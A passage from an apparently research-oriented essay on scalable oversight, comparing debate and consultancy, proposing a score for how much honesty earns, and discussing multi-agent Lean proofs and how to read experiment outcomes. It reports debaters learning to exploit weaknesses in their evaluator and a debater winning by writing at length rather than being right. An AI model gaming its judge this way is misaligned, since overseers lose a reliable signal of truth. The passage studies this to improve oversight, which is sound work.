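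Others have had less success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used a related procedure to train debaters on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the model that evaluated them, or settled into uninformative play.

### What honesty earns

Once an expert is training to win, the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of a method. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a procedure in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics. The judge would therefore score over 90% while providing no oversight, since the expert would get the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

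Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure that difference in earnings. Let p(true) be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an expert argue for that. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

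Applying this to the human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues changes the results somewhat. The table uses the share of sessions that each kind of expert won as a rough substitute for the judge's probabilities. I estimated the 88% from the overall accuracy of 74%, assuming that half of the human consultants argued for each side.

| Procedure | Expert arguing for the truth wins | Expert arguing for a falsehood wins | Difference in logs |
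|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 16% | 1.66 |
| Human consultancy | 88% | 40% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 22% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 74% | 13% | 1.74 |

With human experts, debate was only ten points more accurate than consultancy, but it gave honesty about twice the advantage. With GPT-4, consultancy does better than debate because GPT-4 is bad at defending wrong answers. The measure is limited by how well current models can lie, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge.

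In the paper's own experiment with the calculator, debate did best, and consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone. The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

### Proofs by a thousand agents

Researchers can choose a task that is already too large for any single worker but has an answer someone can check, instead of making a small task artificially hard. Writing computer-checked proofs is the clearest example. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out every step of an argument, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows.

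In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Even at one token per line, those lines would not fit in a context window of 10 million tokens, so no one had to impose a limit to make the agents share the work.

Martin (2026) recounts in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts to divide up the project failed because the agents lost track of its state and stopped working together effectively. A shared graph fixed this by linking each statement to the smaller statements an agent had split it into. Each piece had its own file, and an agent could look up which pieces were ready for work.

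In November, 1,000 agents did the same in 28.7 hours without that system or a researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Their proof was somewhat under two million lines, a seventh as long as the first.

Such a proof suits decomposition much better than a story does. An agent that needs a lemma has to know exactly what the lemma states, but can ignore how another agent proved it. The frown question doesn't divide this way, because the worker who reads about the smile can't tell that the number of teeth will matter. Mistakes in the proof also don't build up as they would along a chain of unchecked workers, because Lean rejects a faulty step and an agent can try again before other agents rely on it.

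These projects are therefore good evidence that a very large task can be split among many workers, if each piece is precisely defined and a machine can check it. They are weaker evidence that models can find the right way to split a task. The agents in November started with a list of 60 statements, 59 of them milestones toward the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. People had also found the mathematical argument long before. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, identifies the source of the September proof as a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

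Using Lean limits what this example can show about oversight, because Lean replaces the fallible judge with a proof checker that is unaffected by flattery, fatigue or emphatic wording. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which is manageable for Fermat's Last Theorem but would be very difficult for a claim such as "this drug is safe". Lean also checks only the proof. To supervise the agents' work along the way, Anthropic needed a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran and a monitor that reviewed the agents' actions, both of which can make mistakes.

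Researchers could reintroduce a fallible judge. They could take statements from a large formal proof, subtly alter some to make them false, and have two strong models debate each statement in ordinary mathematical language before a weaker model or a student. The true statements would have proofs in Lean, which the judge couldn't access. The debaters would be more skilled than the judge, but the researchers would still know which side was right. They would need to prove each altered statement false, because failing to find a proof of a statement doesn't show that it is false.

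### Reading a success and a failure

Suppose someone thinks three possibilities are equally likely: debate never helps, it helps only by delivering evidence, or it also helps a judge check difficult reasoning. A hidden-story experiment has a 10% chance of a positive result if debate never helps, and a 90% chance otherwise. A badly designed experiment, with too little time or very short arguments, has only a 50% chance of a positive result even if debate helps. With these invented numbers, the probabilities change as follows.

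| Possibility | Before | After a success | After a failure | After a failure, bad design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate never helps | 33% | 5% | 82% | 47% |
| It only delivers evidence | 33% | 47% | 9% | 26% |
| It also helps with checking | 33% | 47% | 9% | 26% |

A success with hidden stories should make people more hopeful about superhuman tasks, because it nearly rules out the possibility that debate is useless. But it leaves the other two possibilities equally likely, and repeating it with more stories wouldn't change that. To tell them apart, researchers need judges who can see the whole problem, as in the work of Elasky and colleagues. A hidden-story success does fairly directly support using debate when the overseer could understand the evidence but has no time to find it.

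In a test of decomposition, if capped workers recover most of the gap on a story, workers who understand their own pages can pass on enough for someone else to answer. That result would not show whether they could do so with pages they only half understood.

Failures are often caused by the experiment's design. Debate experiments failed in 2022, for example, but the next two years brought better results. Failure under a 500-token cap may likewise reflect the cap. It is convincing evidence against the method if it persists under looser caps, with trained workers and a task on which the whole-text reader does well. Such a failure would probably be more informative than a success, because a method that can't get a plain English sentence to a judge has little prospect with a proof.

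A failure is more informative when it exposes a particular weakness. Bob beat the judge by writing at length, without being right, and a stronger debater could do the same. A better judge might resist this tactic, so its success doesn't show that debate fails in general. But anyone who trains debaters against a judge that favours long answers should expect them to learn to write at length. If debate succeeds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could still fail with a stronger debater, which may find tricks that Flash never tried.
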